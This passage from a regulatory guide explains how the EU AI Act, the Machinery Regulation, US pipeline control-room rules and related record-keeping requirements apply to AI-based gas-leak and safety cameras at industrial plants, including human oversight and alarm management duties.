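| Patrols a heating plant, detection only | Not high-risk under the draft guidelines | None |
| Closes valves in a critical entity's gas network | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety device under an Annex I law other than machinery, with outside assessment | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
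| Stops a machine when someone gets too close | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

The directive on equipment for explosive atmospheres is one of the laws in Annex I. RedLook's camera is certified under it as safe to use where flammable gas may occasionally be present. The certificate doesn't show that the camera detects gas reliably, and it doesn't make the software a safety component.

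The two high-risk dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system already in service by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining a detector would count as a significant change, which is another reason to ask for notice of software updates.

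A plant can also take on the vendor's duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. This could happen if a critical entity connected an advisory gas camera to its shutdown valves. The original vendor would normally have to help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The plant should check the manual for this restriction before connecting the camera.

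### What human oversight means under the Act

Article 14, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may trust its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
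- stop the system safely

A camera may trigger automatic responses, such as closing a valve, without a person approving each alarm, as long as people can monitor it and intervene. To switch off a malfunctioning detector safely, the plant needs a substitute ready, because the building could otherwise be left without gas detection.

Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who can dismiss alarms but isn't allowed to call out a crew would probably not have the necessary authority. Companies must also follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

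### Cameras in machinery

The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the aim was to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 14 on oversight, but the amendments don't require them to reflect Article 26.

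The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is uncertain whether this covers a detector that stops learning before delivery. A buyer should ask which assessment the manufacturer used and why. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until specific standards appear, risk assessments should be based on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

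A camera on a production line is a safety device if it protects people, for example by stopping a robot arm before it hits someone. A camera that stops an oven line because of a wrong gasket is not a safety device, since it protects only the product.

### Pipeline control rooms

Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets binding rules for pipeline control rooms, in sections 192.631 (gas) and 195.446 (hazardous liquids). They apply where controllers monitor and operate a pipeline through a computer control system. The rules presumably cover camera alarms that reach controllers through that system as safety-related alarms, but probably not camera alarms emailed to a maintenance team.

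The operator needs a written alarm management plan. Every month, staff have to identify points affecting safety that gave false alarms, or whose alarms were inhibited for longer than the work in progress required. At least once a year, they must check alarm settings, review the plan, and confirm that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react. If the invented site fed its alarms to such a control room, all 20 cameras would probably be on the false-alarm list every month.

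The rules set no maximum number of alarms per hour, but they require clear responsibility for decisions. Procedures must define each controller's authority, state who may overrule a controller, and provide for recording shift handovers. If staff depart from the procedures, the operator must be able to show that this was necessary for safety. At Marshall, staff exceeded the ten-minute limit, and it would have been hard to show that safety required it.

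Non-binding government advice goes further on AI. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from Australia and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment). The document holds people responsible for functional safety and advises that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. It also recommends having a safe fallback for when the AI fails, and warns that relying heavily on AI can erode the skills staff need to run a plant manually. This advice supports regular drills in which staff look for leaks with the camera system switched off.

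### Records an operator should be able to show

The EPA record-keeping rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *What are my additional recordkeeping and reporting requirements*, is a useful minimum even for plants it doesn't cover. The table combines its requirements with the records needed for the other roles.

| Use of the cameras | Records | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Role of each alarm, thresholds, masks, software versions, test results, who dismissed each alarm and why | Mostly good practice |
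| US leak surveys | Monitoring plan; dates of screenings and results; name of the screening operator; method, threshold and spatial resolution; any required calibrations; results and follow-up inspections | Binding |
| Safety function | Risk calculation, specification, independent assessment, periodic tests, approved changes | Voluntary standard unless a law, permit or contract requires it |
| High-risk system in the EU | Instructions, automatic logs, names and training of the people who oversee it | Mostly binding from the date that applies |
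| US pipeline control room | Alarm plan, monthly and yearly reviews, shift handovers, reasons for departing from procedures | Binding |

Under MATM-018, the operator must produce a detection report after every screening, even if the cameras detected nothing or never had enough valid viewing time. SENSIA's staff must also record the camera's condition on arrival and confirm at installation that its built-in software matches the factory-calibrated version.

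A good way to test the records is to ask staff to reconstruct one alarm from last year. They should be able to find the video, the score, the threshold, the software version and the weather, and show who made the decision and on what evidence. They should then reconstruct a day without alarms, showing that each camera was running, had a clear view and was within its operating envelope.
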